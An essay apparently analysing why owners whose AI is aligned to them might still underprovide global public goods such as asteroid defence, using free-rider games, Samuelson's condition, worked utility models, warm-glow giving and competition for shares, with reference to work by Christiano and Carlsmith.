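# Underprovision of global public goods among owners with aligned AI

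## Owners with aligned AI, and what makes a good public

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can withhold from people who did not pay. National defence, clean air and scientific ideas are standard examples. Economists generally expect self-interested people to spend too little on such goods, because each person benefits whether or not they pay. They call this underprovision. Researchers are trying to build AI that reliably does what its owner wants, but even if they succeed, the owners might still spend too little on public goods.

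Suppose a thousand owners hold all the world's resources. An owner, or principal, is a person, firm or state that holds resources and has AI acting on its behalf. These owners' AI is excellent and aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its owner wants. A planetary defence system that could deflect asteroids would protect all of them. Say it costs 20,000 units of money and is worth 100 to each owner, or 100,000 in total. Split evenly, the cost is 20 each. Every owner would happily pay 20 for something worth 100, but they still might not buy it.

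### Keeping a share of the future

One reason for optimism about such owners is that they could compete with AI that nobody controls. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) considered a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control the other 99%. If the humans can copy any method the AI uses to gain influence, they can expect to keep 99% of the influence. The assumption in the title is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the distant future, a human group of similar size could use an analogous one and gain about as much "flexible influence".

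Influence is flexible when its holder can decide later what to use it for. Money in the bank, for example, is more flexible than a half-built factory. Flexibility matters because people don't yet know what they will want in the long run, so an AI that serves them well may have to gather resources first and leave the choice of goals open.

Christiano takes the 99% from a theorem that Jessica Taylor proved in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, players compete for fractions of a prize, and the fractions always add up to one. Suppose 100 players take part under rules that treat them all alike, and one of them is an unaligned AI. The other 99 learn the AI's strategy, and each independently plays the same strategy. All 100 players are then in the same position, so each expects 1% of the prize, and the 99 together expect 99%.

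In the general version, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above one, can secure at least that fraction of the prize in expectation. A commenter pointed out that the guarantee doesn't improve between those steps, so a coalition with just under two-thirds of the players may get no more than half. The coalition also has to know its opponent's strategy, and Taylor concedes it is unclear what copying a strategy means when two players start from different positions.

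Even if we grant all of that, the prize in a unit-sum game has a fixed size. An owner's holdings are what it has in absolute terms, and its share is the fraction of all resources that its holdings make up. If every owner's holdings doubled, or an asteroid destroyed half of everyone's property, every share would stay the same, and so would every payoff in Taylor's game. The thousand owners could therefore each keep a thousandth of the world's resources while leaving the planet undefended.

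The step from "humans keep 99% of the influence" to "humans get roughly 99% of what they could have had" needs another premise. Christiano's is that diverse agents should approach efficient outcomes, where no change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. If an outcome were inefficient, one would expect capable agents to find such a change and make it, but Christiano says that bargaining failures make this uncertain.

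In a comment under Christiano's post, Wei Dai complained that people switch between two meanings of the strategy-stealing assumption. On the narrow meaning, humans capture a similar amount of flexible influence. The broader meaning adds that the world and human values are such that capturing this influence leads to an acceptable outcome. Underprovision of public goods could make the broader assumption fail even if the narrow one holds. Owners' shares of influence may shift for other reasons, for instance because those who save more gain influence relative to those who spend, but even if shares stayed stable, the owners might not jointly buy what they all want.

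### Which goods have this problem

The efficiency premise is fairly plausible for ordinary trade. If one owner's mine is worth more to another owner, the two can agree on a price that leaves both better off. Nobody else needs to agree, and neither can benefit without taking part. Economists use two properties to explain how planetary defence differs.

A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if it is possible to keep people from using it. The economist Paul Samuelson defined non-rival goods in 1954, and Richard Musgrave added the test of excludability in 1959, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* traces the origins of the theory back to John Stuart Mill and other earlier writers. Together the properties give four kinds of good:

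| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| Excludable | Private good: a bowl of rice | Club good: a film in a cinema |
| Non-excludable | Common-pool good: fish in the open sea | Public good: planetary defence |

Of the two properties, non-excludability is the main cause of underprovision. *Public goods and government action* (Anomaly, 2015) describes how people respond when a costly good is open to everyone. Some hold back in the hope that others will pay. Others would be willing to pay, but they expect this and hold back too, because they doubt that enough money will come in to make their own payment worthwhile. A cinema avoids this problem because it can turn away anyone without a ticket, even though one more viewer in an empty seat costs it nothing.

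Goods can move between cells of the table. Radio broadcasts used to be a public good because anyone with a receiver could tune in, but digital technology made it possible to shut out people who don't pay. Law matters as much as technology. Land is a private good because courts and police will enforce the owner's right to it, while a fence alone keeps out few determined people. Owners with very capable AI could presumably invent many new ways to exclude people, which would move some goods out of the bottom row. A hardened bunker under one owner's estate is already a private good, but deflecting the asteroid is a public good because it can't be done for only some of the people on the planet.

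An owner also can't choose its own amount of the good. Any extra protection it buys covers its neighbours too, and an owner that wants none still gets the same protection as everyone else.

Public goods also differ in how far they reach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists fire protection as a local public good, national defence as a national one and climate change mitigation as a global one. A global public good benefits people everywhere, so all of humanity has a reason to pay for it. Anomaly argues that scale makes private provision harder, and sometimes impossible. People who would share a playground can usually find one another and write a contract. People who would share a global good often can't, and negotiators struggle to tell free riders, who want the good but hope others will pay, from honest holdouts, who don't want it. An owner with most of its property on Mars might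 care little about defending Earth, and an owner with everything on Earth has a reason to claim the same indifference.

### What each owner gains by not paying

A example with two owners, A and B, shows the incentive. A small defence system costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of them. They split the cost if both pay, but if only one pays, that owner covers all of it. The numbers come from a radio station example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The first number in each cell is A's gain and the second is B's.

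| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | 25, 25 | −50, 100 |
| A does not pay | 100, −50 | 0, 0 |

If B pays, A gets 25 by paying and 100 by not paying. If B doesn't pay, A loses 50 by paying and breaks even by not paying. Either way, A does better by not paying, and the same is true for B. So neither pays, and both end up with nothing. This outcome is an equilibrium because neither owner can gain by changing only its own choice. It is also inefficient, because both would be better off if both paid. Enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it is called free-riding. Here both owners try to free-ride, so the good isn't provided.

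*Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of AI agents, states the gap in general form as W(a°) > W(a*), where W is the sum of everyone's payoffs, a° is the set of choices that maximizes W, and a* is the equilibrium. According to the paper, this holds in games where individual and collective interests partly conflict, because someone can still gain by departing from a°. In the table, W is 50 when both owners pay and 0 at the equilibrium, and an owner who stops paying while the other still pays gains 75.

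That is a little too general, because the result depends on the rules for paying. Suppose each owner is asked to pledge 75, and the money is returned unless both pledge. If A refuses, nobody builds the system, and A gets 0 instead of 25. A is now pivotal, meaning its payment decides whether the good exists, and so is B. Neither can free-ride on the other, so both paying is an equilibrium.

David Hume saw this in 1739, in a passage that Anomaly quotes. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each knows the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. Hume thought a thousand people couldn't, because it is hard for them to work out so complicated a plan together, and harder to carry it out while each "seeks a pretext to free himself of the trouble and expence". Good AI should help a lot with the planning, but it may not remove the pretexts, because they come from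 what each person stands to gain.

To see how much that is, go back to the thousand owners, and suppose that each payment of 20 buys one more interceptor and adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance that the system protects everyone. A payment is then worth 0.1 to each owner. For a single owner, the possible results include these:

- If everyone pays, it gains 80.
- If nobody pays, it gains 0.
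- If everyone else pays and it doesn't, it gains 99.9.
- If it pays and nobody else does, it loses 19.9.

Whatever the other 999 do, an owner is 19.9 better off for not paying. No single payment decides anything much. (When owners can give any amount they like, and some are far richer than others, working out the size of the shortfall takes a more detailed model.)

The efficiency premise runs into a problem here. All thousand owners would prefer everybody paying to nobody paying, but each would like it even better if only the others paid. They need some way to bind one another to an agreement before they will all pay.

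### Why alignment does not remove the problem

This happens even when owners understand the situation and their AIs are loyal. If an owner cares only about its own gain and no binding deal is on offer, the right advice from its AI is to keep the 20. An AI that paid anyway would be spending the owner's money against the owner's interest, which would be a failure of alignment in the sense used here. A faithful AI might look for a deal that binds everyone, but it would also look for a way to exempt its owner from paying.

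Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. An AI is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever the side effects for other people, and socially aligned if it pursues society's goals, taking into account everyone it affects. They note that Christiano's definition of an aligned AI, as one that is trying to do what its operator wants, seems to describe direct alignment. In one of their examples, a developer builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, learns that it is increasing political polarisation, and carries on. The system is directly aligned, because it does what the developer wants, but it is not socially aligned.

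Side effects can also be good, and only the good ones matter for public goods. Korinek and Balwit mention a tool for scientific discovery whose benefits to society far exceed what its developer earns from it. A directly aligned AI would advise the developer to invest only until the developer's own returns stop covering the cost, ignoring the benefits to everyone else.

Others have since made much the same point about AI agents. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, observe that competent agents acting rationally for their principals can still produce poor results for the group. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that individual alignment does not guarantee aligned group behaviour, but concedes that none of the studies it cites established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.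 This weakens the experimental case, though it does less harm to the argument from payoffs, in which we assume perfect loyalty and work out what a loyal agent would do.

### Owners who care about other people

All of this assumes that owners care only about themselves. Most people also care about others, and an aligned AI would take on whatever concern for others its owner has. According to Korinek and Balwit, direct alignment counts effects on other people to the extent that the operator is altruistic. If every operator were perfectly altruistic and right about what other people want, solving direct alignment would also solve social alignment.

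With a thousand owners, fairly modest concern for the others is enough to make an owner pay. A payment of 20 brings the payer 0.1 and the other owners 99.9 in total. An owner who values another owner's gain at a fifth of its own therefore values the payment at slightly over 20 and pays, while one who values it at a tenth values the payment at about 10 and doesn't pay. The problem can shrink or vanish without a contract or tax, but only if concern for strangers is strong enough relative to the cost of the good. Owners may also want some things to exist for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit, though Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) predicts free-riding on those as well.

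Real AI systems may not be purely loyal to their owners either. The research group Forethought argues in *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* that companies should give AI some drive to benefit people other than the user. By its account, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models leaves limited room for this, while OpenAI's specification for its models forbids the assistant to adopt the benefit of society as an independent goal. Forethought favours only weak drives, which should generally give way to the user's control over the AI. An AI with such drives might well tell its owner about the asteroid fund and argue for joining, but it probably wouldn't send the 20 if the owner said no.

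## What each owner contributes when acting alone

In the asteroid example, each owner either paid 20 or kept it. Most public goods come in larger or smaller amounts, though, and owners can contribute any amount they like. The shortfall is the difference between the efficient amount of the good and the amount owners buy when each decides alone.

### Samuelson's condition

Paul Samuelson gave the standard test for the efficient amount in 1954. Ask each owner how much private spending it would give up for one more unit of the good. This is the owner's marginal benefit. Everyone can use the extra unit, so its value to the group is the sum of all the answers. At the efficient amount, that sum equals the cost of the unit:

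MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MB_N = cost of one more unit

If the sum is higher than the cost, the owners could split the cost of another unit so that all of them are better off. If it is lower, they could cut back and share the savings.

An owner acting alone considers only its own benefit from each additional unit, and stops buying when that benefit falls to the unit's cost. In the asteroid example, the owners' combined benefit from an interceptor was five times its cost, but each owner's benefit was only a two-hundredth of that cost.

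Bergstrom (2002), in *Allocation and Distribution*, a lecture for economics students, credits Erik Lindahl and Howard Bowen with realising before Samuelson that the benefits have to be summed. Samuelson made it clear that the efficient amount can depend on who holds the wealth, because richer people will usually pay more for the same good. In one of Bergstrom's examples, Claude cares more about the public good than Dorothy does. If they have equal private spending, it is efficient to put 60% of their joint wealth into the good. The efficient share falls towards half as Dorothy gets more of the private spending, and rises towards two-thirds as Claude gets more. So there may be no single efficient amount for owners with different tastes, although there is one in the example that follows.

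### A worked example

Suppose N owners split total wealth W equally. Each spends x on itself and gives the rest to a public good that costs 1 per unit. G is the total amount of the good, from everyone's gifts together. Each owner's utility is

ln x + a ln G

where a measures how much it cares about the good relative to its private spending. With logarithms, every doubling of G adds the same amount of utility. An owner's marginal benefit from the good, measured in private spending, works out as ax/G.

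An owner acting alone gives until ax/G = 1, which means G = ax. The owners' private spending adds up to whatever they don't give, so Nx = W − G. Putting these together gives

G (acting alone) = aW/(N + a)

For the efficient amount, Samuelson's condition adds up all N marginal benefits, so N × ax/G = 1. Then G = a(W − G), and

G (efficient) = aW/(1 + a)

Dividing one by the other, owners acting alone supply a fraction (1 + a)/(N + a) of the efficient amount. Here are the results for a = 0.1 and total wealth of one million:

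| Number of owners | Supplied when acting alone | Efficient amount | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90,909 | 90,909 | 100% |
| 10 | 9,901 | 90,909 | about 11% |
| 100 | 999 | 90,909 | about 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 90,909 | about 0.11% |

A single owner of everything supplies the efficient amount because it receives all the benefit, assuming nobody else is affected. With a thousand owners who each have 1,000, each gives about 0.1, while the efficient plan would take about 91 from each. Acting alone, each owner would need about 80% more private spending to be as well off as under the efficient plan.

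It doesn't help much if owners care more about the good. With a = 1, the efficient plan puts half of all wealth into the good, but a thousand owners acting alone supply only 0.2% of that amount.

The shortfall is so large because gifts displace one another. When the others give one more unit, an owner in this example cuts its own gift by 1/(1 + a), or about 0.91. New owners therefore add almost nothing to the total, even if they bring their own wealth. One owner with 1,000 supplies 91, ten such owners supply 99 in total, and a million supply just under 100. *Public Goods Agreements with Other-Regarding Preferences* (Kolstad, 2011) describes the same pattern in the general model, where total giving approaches a finite limit as the number of people grows. The efficient amount, however, keeps growing with the number of people who benefit.

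If anything, this example overstates how much owners would give. With logarithmic utility, the good is extremely valuable when there is hardly any of it, so at least one owner always gives something. In the asteroid example, an interceptor was never worth more than 0.1 to any one owner, and nobody gave anything. Owners who also want a larger share of the world's resources have another reason to give less.

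### What greater wealth does

If AI makes everyone a thousand times richer, W rises a thousandfold. The amount owners supply when acting alone and the efficient amount rise by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 0.11%. The ratio also stays the same if AI makes the good cheaper. At half the price, both amounts double.

A constant ratio is less of a problem when people need only a limited amount of the good. Once the thousand owners are about 909 times richer, they supply as much when acting alone as would have been efficient before the growth. If that amount was enough to deal with every dangerous asteroid, the remaining gap might not matter much. The gap would matter for a good like medical research, where richer owners keep finding more worth buying, or if the growth in wealth came with new dangers.

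Even this depends on the form of the utility function. If utility is x + b ln G instead, the marginal benefit is b/G, however rich the owner is. Owners acting alone stop contributing at G = b, while the efficient amount is Nb. Neither amount depends on wealth, so once the owners can afford these amounts, they spend any further wealth on themselves.

Bergstrom considers this second form unrealistic. If it were right, rich communities would choose the same public goods as poor ones, and rich people who paid a higher tax rate than their poorer neighbours would always want less public spending than those neighbours. He says the evidence strongly contradicts both predictions.

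Charity records also fit the logarithmic form better. *Charitable Giving* (Andreoni and Payne, 2013) reports that individual giving in the United States stayed between 1.7% and 2.4% of disposable income from 1970 to 2010. Americans became much richer over those forty years, so if extra wealth added nothing to giving, the percentage should have dropped a lot. This is only a rough check, because much of the money went to churches and other causes that aren't pure public goods. Still, it seems reasonable to expect richer owners to give more in absolute terms, though not necessarily a larger fraction.

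### When one owner is much larger than the rest

Underprovision is close to its worst when owners are equal. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups tend to do worse than small ones at providing public goods, partly because each member gets a smaller part of the benefit. He made an exception for "privileged groups", where at least one member gains enough from the good to justify paying its whole cost alone.

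If each owner's benefit from the asteroid defence system is proportional to its holdings, an owner with a quarter of everything would gain 25,000 from a system that costs 20,000. It would therefore buy the system even if nobody else paid, and the other owners would get it free. Olson described this pattern in groups with unequal members as a tendency for the small to exploit the great.

When the good can be supplied in any amount, a large owner buys some of it, but less than the efficient amount. If owners have the earlier utility function, ln x + a ln G with a = 0.1, but differ in wealth, an owner with less than 1/(1 + a), or about 91%, of the richest owner's wealth gives nothing. If everyone else is below that line, the richest owner pays for everything and supplies a fraction of the efficient amount equal to its share of total wealth. For example, an owner with half the world's wealth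 supplies half the efficient amount.

James Andreoni's *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (1988) showed that the fraction of people who contribute falls to zero as the economy grows. The cut-off explains this result, because among a great many people with different incomes, nearly everyone's income is too far below the highest for them to give anything.

### Moving wealth between owners

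Moving wealth to an owner that cares more about the good often doesn't increase the total supply. The economist Peter Warr found this in 1983, and Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian proved a more general version in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986). Their neutrality theorem implies that a small redistribution of wealth among contributors leaves the total supply unchanged.

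For example, suppose A has 105 and B has 100, with the same utility function as before. A gives 7.4 and B gives 2.4, so the total is 9.8. If 1 then moves from A to B, A cuts its gift to 6.4 and B raises its to 3.4. The total is still 9.8, and each spends as much on itself as before. Neither has a reason to change anything else, because each cares only about its own private spending and the total supply.

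The two owners here have the same tastes, but the theorem doesn't need that. According to Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of the result and its extensions, it does need some other conditions:

- Wealth moves only between owners who already contribute.
- Nobody loses as much as it was giving, so everyone can still afford the same private spending and remain a contributor.
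- Owners care about the total supply and not about who paid for it.

*Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality also fails if contributors take into account how their gifts change the relative prices of private goods. This could easily apply to a thousand owners who hold all the world's resources, since some would be large enough to move prices.

A larger transfer violates the second condition. If 50 moves from B to A, A has 155 and B has 50. B then stops giving, A gives 14.1, and supply rises by almost half. But B is far worse off, so this is a weak argument for concentrating wealth.

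However, such a transfer sometimes benefits everyone. Faias and colleagues describe a result by Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler in which non-contributors give money to a contributor. Suppose one of the thousand owners has 2,000 and the other 999 have about 999 each. Only the richest owner contributes, and it supplies 182. If each of the others gives it 1, it keeps most of the money but raises supply to 273. The increase is worth about 40 to each owner who paid 1. But owners can also free-ride on each other's payments, so the transfer needs some form of collective action.

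### Warm glow

The model predicts less charitable giving than we see in practice. It implies that only a tiny fraction of people in a country as large as the United States would give anything. *Charitable Giving* (Andreoni 2007) reports that almost 70% of American households say they give to charity, and that total giving in 2005 was around 1.9% of personal income.

The model also wrongly predicts how contributors respond to government spending. If a government taxes contributors and spends the money on the good, neutrality implies that they will cut their own gifts by the same amount. Andreoni reports that most studies found little of this crowding out, and some found none, though an analysis by Abigail Payne that used better methods put it at around 50%. Part of that 50% may occur because charities do less fundraising after they receive a grant. Andreoni also found incomplete crowding out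 in a laboratory test, reported in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*.

Andreoni's explanation, in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990), is that people get a "warm glow" from the act of giving itself. He also listed social pressure, guilt and sympathy as possible motives. In the model, an owner's utility now depends on its private spending, the total supply and the size of its own gift. An owner gets the warm glow only from its own gift, so it can't free-ride on others' gifts for that part of its utility.

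Warm glow can raise supply substantially. If each of the thousand equal owners gets an extra 0.02 ln g of utility from its own gift g, each gives about 2% of its wealth, roughly the share Americans give. Total supply then rises from 100 to about 19,700, which is still only around a fifth of the efficient amount.

Owners who give for the warm glow may not give to what the group most needs. Andreoni and Payne note that religious organisations receive the most donations in the United States, while donors of more than a million dollars give mostly to education and health. A new university building named after the donor probably produces more glow than a thousandth of an asteroid defence system. Even without warm glow, Cornes and Itaya (2004) found in *Models with Two or More Public Goods* that when there are many public goods, people who give voluntarily typically supply the wrong mix as well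 as too little.

It is also unclear how much warm glow to expect from the largest owners. Andreoni cites tax data in which the share of income people give rises only modestly with income, to about 4% for Americans who earn over 2.5 million dollars a year. Firms and states don't have feelings as people do, although the people who run them might enjoy being generous with their money. Corporations accounted for only 5% of American giving in 2005.

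### Whether the glow survives when an AI does the giving

An owner with capable AI could have it do most of the work of giving, including choosing the causes and amounts. Would the owner still feel good about the gifts?

*Warm-Glow Giving and Freedom to be Selfish* (Evren and Minardi, 2011) ties the warm glow to free choice. In its model, the glow depends on how much private consumption a person gives up compared with the most selfish option available. Someone who could have kept 1,000 but gives away 20 has sacrificed 20. If the law takes the same 20, the person feels no glow because they could not have kept it.

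If this is right, owners can delegate their giving to an AI and still feel the warm glow, as long as they can tell the AI to stop. A permanent commitment could remove the glow, because the owner can no longer choose to be selfish. Owners who give for the glow might therefore avoid the binding deals that would solve the free-rider problem.

Butera and Houser (2018, *Delegating altruism*) ran a laboratory experiment with real donations and found that people gave no less when algorithms picked efficient recipients and donors had less control over where the money went. In an earlier version of the study with the same title (Butera and Houser, 2016), donors who had control reported more warm glow, but control made little difference to how much they gave.

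Rich donors may care more about control. *Getting the Rich and Powerful to Give* (Kessler, Milkman and Zhang, 2018) reports an experiment in which the University of Pennsylvania sent donation requests to 32,174 alumni. Half of the reply cards asked which of four university priorities mattered most to the donor. Among alumni from the richest neighbourhoods who gave, the question raised the average gift by 134%, from $192. Among those who sat on company boards, it raised the average by 352%, from $158. The question had little effect on other alumni. These estimates rest on only about 50 donors from the richest neighbourhoods and 25 board members, and the question didn't make anyone more likely to give. The university also treated all the money as unrestricted, whatever the answers, so donors responded to a false sense of control. An AI that consulted its owner before each gift could presumably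 produce the same feeling, and could also act on the answers.

Chen's *Intermediated Social Preferences* reports a result less favourable to delegation. Online workers graded another person's work and decided how to split a bonus, and they were less generous when told that a new algorithm might carry out the split. The workers still chose the split themselves, so the mere presence of an algorithm seems to have been enough to reduce their generosity. An owner that delegates the whole decision is further removed from the recipient than these workers were.

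AI could also affect whether requests for money reach the owner. Andreoni and Payne observe that people rarely give without an overt request, whether from a friend, a colleague or a televised appeal. An AI that handles its owner's messages would receive many of those requests instead. An owner who enjoys giving might want to see them. Evren and Minardi distinguish such people from reluctant givers, who give only because refusing would feel worse and would rather not have the option. A loyal AI might filter out the requests for a reluctant giver.

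## Why competing for shares weakens the motive to contribute

The owners considered so far care about their own wealth and the public good, and don't mind if other owners get richer. Some owners might mind, because they want a larger share of the world's resources as well as larger holdings. Making money usually helps with both goals, but paying for a public good can make an owner richer while shrinking its share.

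### Richer, with a smaller share

Suppose A and B hold 50 each, and A spends 10 on research that doubles everyone's holdings. A's remaining 40 becomes 80, and B's 50 becomes 100. A is 30 richer than before, but its share has fallen from 50% to about 44%.

More productive research wouldn't help. If an owner has h out of a total of H, and pays x for a good that multiplies everyone's holdings by m, its new share is

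m(h − x) / m(H − x) = (h − x)/(H − x)

The m cancels out, leaving a share smaller than h/H unless the owner already has everything. So an owner that cares only about its share never pays alone for a good that benefits everyone in proportion to their holdings, however large the benefit.

An owner competing for a larger share might pay for a public good that helps it more than others. In the example, the research would have to multiply A's holdings by more than 2.5 while only doubling B's to raise A's share. An owner might also destroy others' property to raise its share. If A spends 10 to destroy 15 of B's property, A ends up with 40 out of 75, or about 53%, and both are poorer.

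Evolutionary theorists call this kind of behaviour spite. Schaffer's 1988 paper *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* showed that natural selection in a finite population favours players who lower their competitors' payoffs as well as raising their own. The effect gets stronger as the population shrinks.

Two players who care only about relative payoffs have nothing to gain by cooperating. In *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games*, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010) subtract the other player's payoff from each player's own, which turns any symmetric two-player game into a zero-sum game. In the earlier example of a small defence system for two owners, each gained 25 if both paid and 0 if neither did. After the subtraction, both outcomes are worth 0 to each owner, and an owner who pays alone ends up 150 behind the other.

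With a thousand equal owners, competition makes little difference. In the asteroid example, an owner who paid for an interceptor lost 19.9 even without competition. If owners compete for shares, what matters is that the payer falls 20 behind everyone else, and this is only slightly worse than losing 19.9.

Competition for shares could deter mainly the large owners. The owner with a quarter of all wealth made a net gain of 5,000 by buying the asteroid defence system alone. If the world's total wealth is a million, the purchase raises the buyer's wealth from 250,000 to 255,000 and the others' combined wealth from 750,000 to 825,000. The buyer's share falls from 25% to 23.6%, so if it cares only about its share, it doesn't buy.

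### Paying at the same rate

If A and B each pay 5 for the research, both end up with 90 and their shares stay at 50%. Any flat-rate levy, which takes the same fraction of wealth from every owner, also leaves shares unchanged. An owner that cares only about its share is therefore indifferent to the levy. If it also had even a slight interest in being richer, it would vote yes, though it would still refuse to pay for the research alone.

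The levy leaves shares unchanged only if it takes the same fraction of each owner's wealth. If an owner with 100 and an owner with 900 both pay 20, the poorer one's share falls from 10% to about 8.3%. Even with an equal fraction, owners still want exemptions. If A and B start with equal wealth and only B pays a tenth of it, A's share rises from 50% to almost 53%, before counting anything the money buys.

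A pure share-seeker wouldn't object to a levy that took half of everyone's wealth and burned it, because all shares would stay the same. A share-seeker's consent to a levy is therefore no evidence that the good it would fund is worth buying.

### When the good is survival

Extinction is different, because nobody has a share of anything afterwards. Suppose an owner with share s spends a fraction c of its wealth to raise the chance of survival from p to p + d. If humanity survives, the owner's share is now s(1 − c)/(1 − sc), since both its own wealth and the world's total have shrunk. Counting extinction as a share of zero, its expected share rises if

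(p + d)/p > (1 − sc)/(1 − c)

If a project costs 0.1% of world wealth, an owner with 10% of world wealth would have to spend 1% of its own wealth to fund it. The right-hand side is then 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. The owner pays if the project raises the chance of survival by at least 0.9% of its current level, for example from 80% to about 80.7%.

An owner that wants to maximize its expected holdings needs (p + d)/p to exceed 1/(1 − c), which is a slightly higher bar. The table gives the smallest relative improvement in the chance of survival that would persuade each owner to pay for the project:

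| Who pays | Owner cares only about its share | Owner cares only about its holdings |
|---|---|---|
| One owner with 50% | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| One owner with 10% | 0.91% | 1.01% |
| One owner with 1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| One owner with 0.1% | no improvement is enough | no improvement is enough |
| Everyone, at a flat rate | any improvement | 0.10% |

Competing for shares doesn't weaken the motive to pay for survival and, if anything, strengthens it a little. The bigger obstacle is that most owners are small. An owner with a thousandth of the world's wealth would have to spend everything it has on this project, whichever goal it pursues.

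These figures assume that losing 1% of its wealth (or of its share) is as bad for an owner as losing 1% of its chance of survival. A very rich owner might hardly notice the money, and would then pay for even a smaller improvement in its chance of survival.

### What happens over many years

Owners who don't care about their share of total wealth can still lose some of it by contributing to public goods. Suppose A and B start with 50% each and earn the same returns, but A gives 1% of its wealth every year to public goods that benefit both equally, while B gives nothing. After a century A has 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, as much wealth as B, so its share is about 27%. After two centuries it is about 12%. Annual funding for public goods also falls, from 0.5% of total wealth at the start to 0.27% after a century, even though A still gives 1% of its own wealth each year.

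This only happens if A gives away money that it would otherwise have invested. If A pays for its gifts by spending less on itself than B does, it keeps its half. Giving away 1% of wealth every year is also a lot. Americans give roughly 2% of their income, which for an owner earning a 5% return is 0.1% of its wealth. At that rate, A's share would still be 47.5% after a century.

Christiano argued in *Why might the future be good?* (2013) that selection favours patience but not selfishness. Patient investors earn higher returns and end up with much of the wealth. Selfish people have no advantage, because someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to gather resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself.

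If that is right, patient altruists might be expected to run the world already. Christiano argues that they don't because people plan badly over long periods and pass on their values unreliably. A foundation, for example, has to keep hiring staff, who bring their own values. He expected machines that could plan ahead and keep their goals to remove these obstacles.

A commenter doubted that humans could build such machines in time, or that they would be efficient enough to survive competition with other designs. Christiano replied that people would probably manage the transition, and put the probability between 50% and 90%.

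In his later essay on strategy-stealing, Christiano again expected savers to gain influence over time, but noted that a majority might tax them. Selection for patience seems both to help and to hurt the provision of public goods. The owners who gain influence would be those who care most about the distant future, so they should value avoiding extinction highly. But they would gain it by investing first and giving later, which works if the aim is to support a large, happy population in a million years but not for asteroid defence, which has to be ready before the asteroid arrives.

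### Carlsmith's "Can goodness compete?"

In a July 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed whether good values would lose out in the long run even if people solved alignment. He separated two problems that he thinks people often conflate.

Carlsmith uses the term "negative-sum dynamics" for competition that leaves everyone worse off than some available alternative. Examples include arms races and a race to colonize space in which each side burns huge amounts of resources to get ahead, although all of them would rather go slower. No one wants this result, so the parties can avoid it by coordinating if they can make credible commitments. Carlsmith is optimistic that they can in many cases. Underprovision among owners who want larger holdings is the same kind of problem, since they would all prefer a world in which everyone contributes.

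Some values may also have a built-in advantage, which is a harder problem. Carlsmith's main example is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wanted to turn galaxies into paperclips would agree to a mutual slowdown because it needs the galaxies, but the locust-like agent has no reason to agree because it wants to burn them. Carlsmith also mentions less exotic advantages, such as a willingness to lie and steal, or having no fragile humans to protect.

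The problem posed by owners that want only a larger share falls somewhere between these two. Such owners gain nothing from a deal that makes everyone richer at the same rate, but they have no reason to oppose it. A locust, by contrast, would presumably resist any levy that slowed it down.

The standard answer to locusts is to stop anyone from creating them, or stop them from growing. Carlsmith says this could involve enforced limits on space colonization, reproduction, technological progress or military build-up. He finds that frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him. A government with this much control could become totalitarian, or end growth and discovery. It might also fail, since it would have to foresee internal conflict and changes in people's values. He still concludes that the best futures probably require constraining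 competition a good deal, at least where locust-like values are concerned.

It isn't clear how much of a threat locusts would be. In the discussion after his talk, Carlsmith conceded that the example is a bit of a cheat, because he gets to pick the rival values that would win. A commenter on the transcript put the chance that space conflict favours defenders at about 80%, and so estimated that unrestrained locusts would reduce the future's value by perhaps 20%. Distances in space are so large that whoever reaches some resources first could probably defend them with a small part of what they yield. The commenter also raised a serious counterargument, that the most efficient structures in space may be easy targets.

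Funding public goods might require much milder restrictions than the ones that worry Carlsmith. If A and B each own half of all wealth and both pay 1% of theirs a year, the levy leaves A's share at 50% even after a century, and the two can still compete in every other way. But the levy has to cover everyone, because an owner who didn't pay would slowly gain on the others.

### When owners would want a larger share

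Most of this argument depends on owners caring about shares for their own sake, which they usually wouldn't, because influence is mostly a means to something else. An owner that wants better medicine or a larger house has little reason to turn down a doubling of its wealth just because its neighbour's wealth would more than double.

Military security is one reason an owner might care about its share of wealth. If B can afford twice as many weapons as before, A may be less safe even though A is richer too. A might then refuse to fund research that B could also use. This matters less the more strongly war favours the defender. If A could hold off an attacker with ten times its wealth, it could safely let its share fall from 50% to 44%.

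Owners might also compete over things in fixed supply, such as land or galaxies. Suppose A and B each have 50 and spend it all on a thousand galaxies, so A gets 500. If someone doubles everyone's money, the price doubles and A still gets 500, so A has no reason to pay for that. But suppose A spends 10 on research that doubles what each galaxy produces. A then gets only 444 galaxies, but they produce as much as 889 would have before. So A should still pay for the research, even though the galaxies are in fixed supply. This competition may also end once all the galaxies have owners who can defend them.

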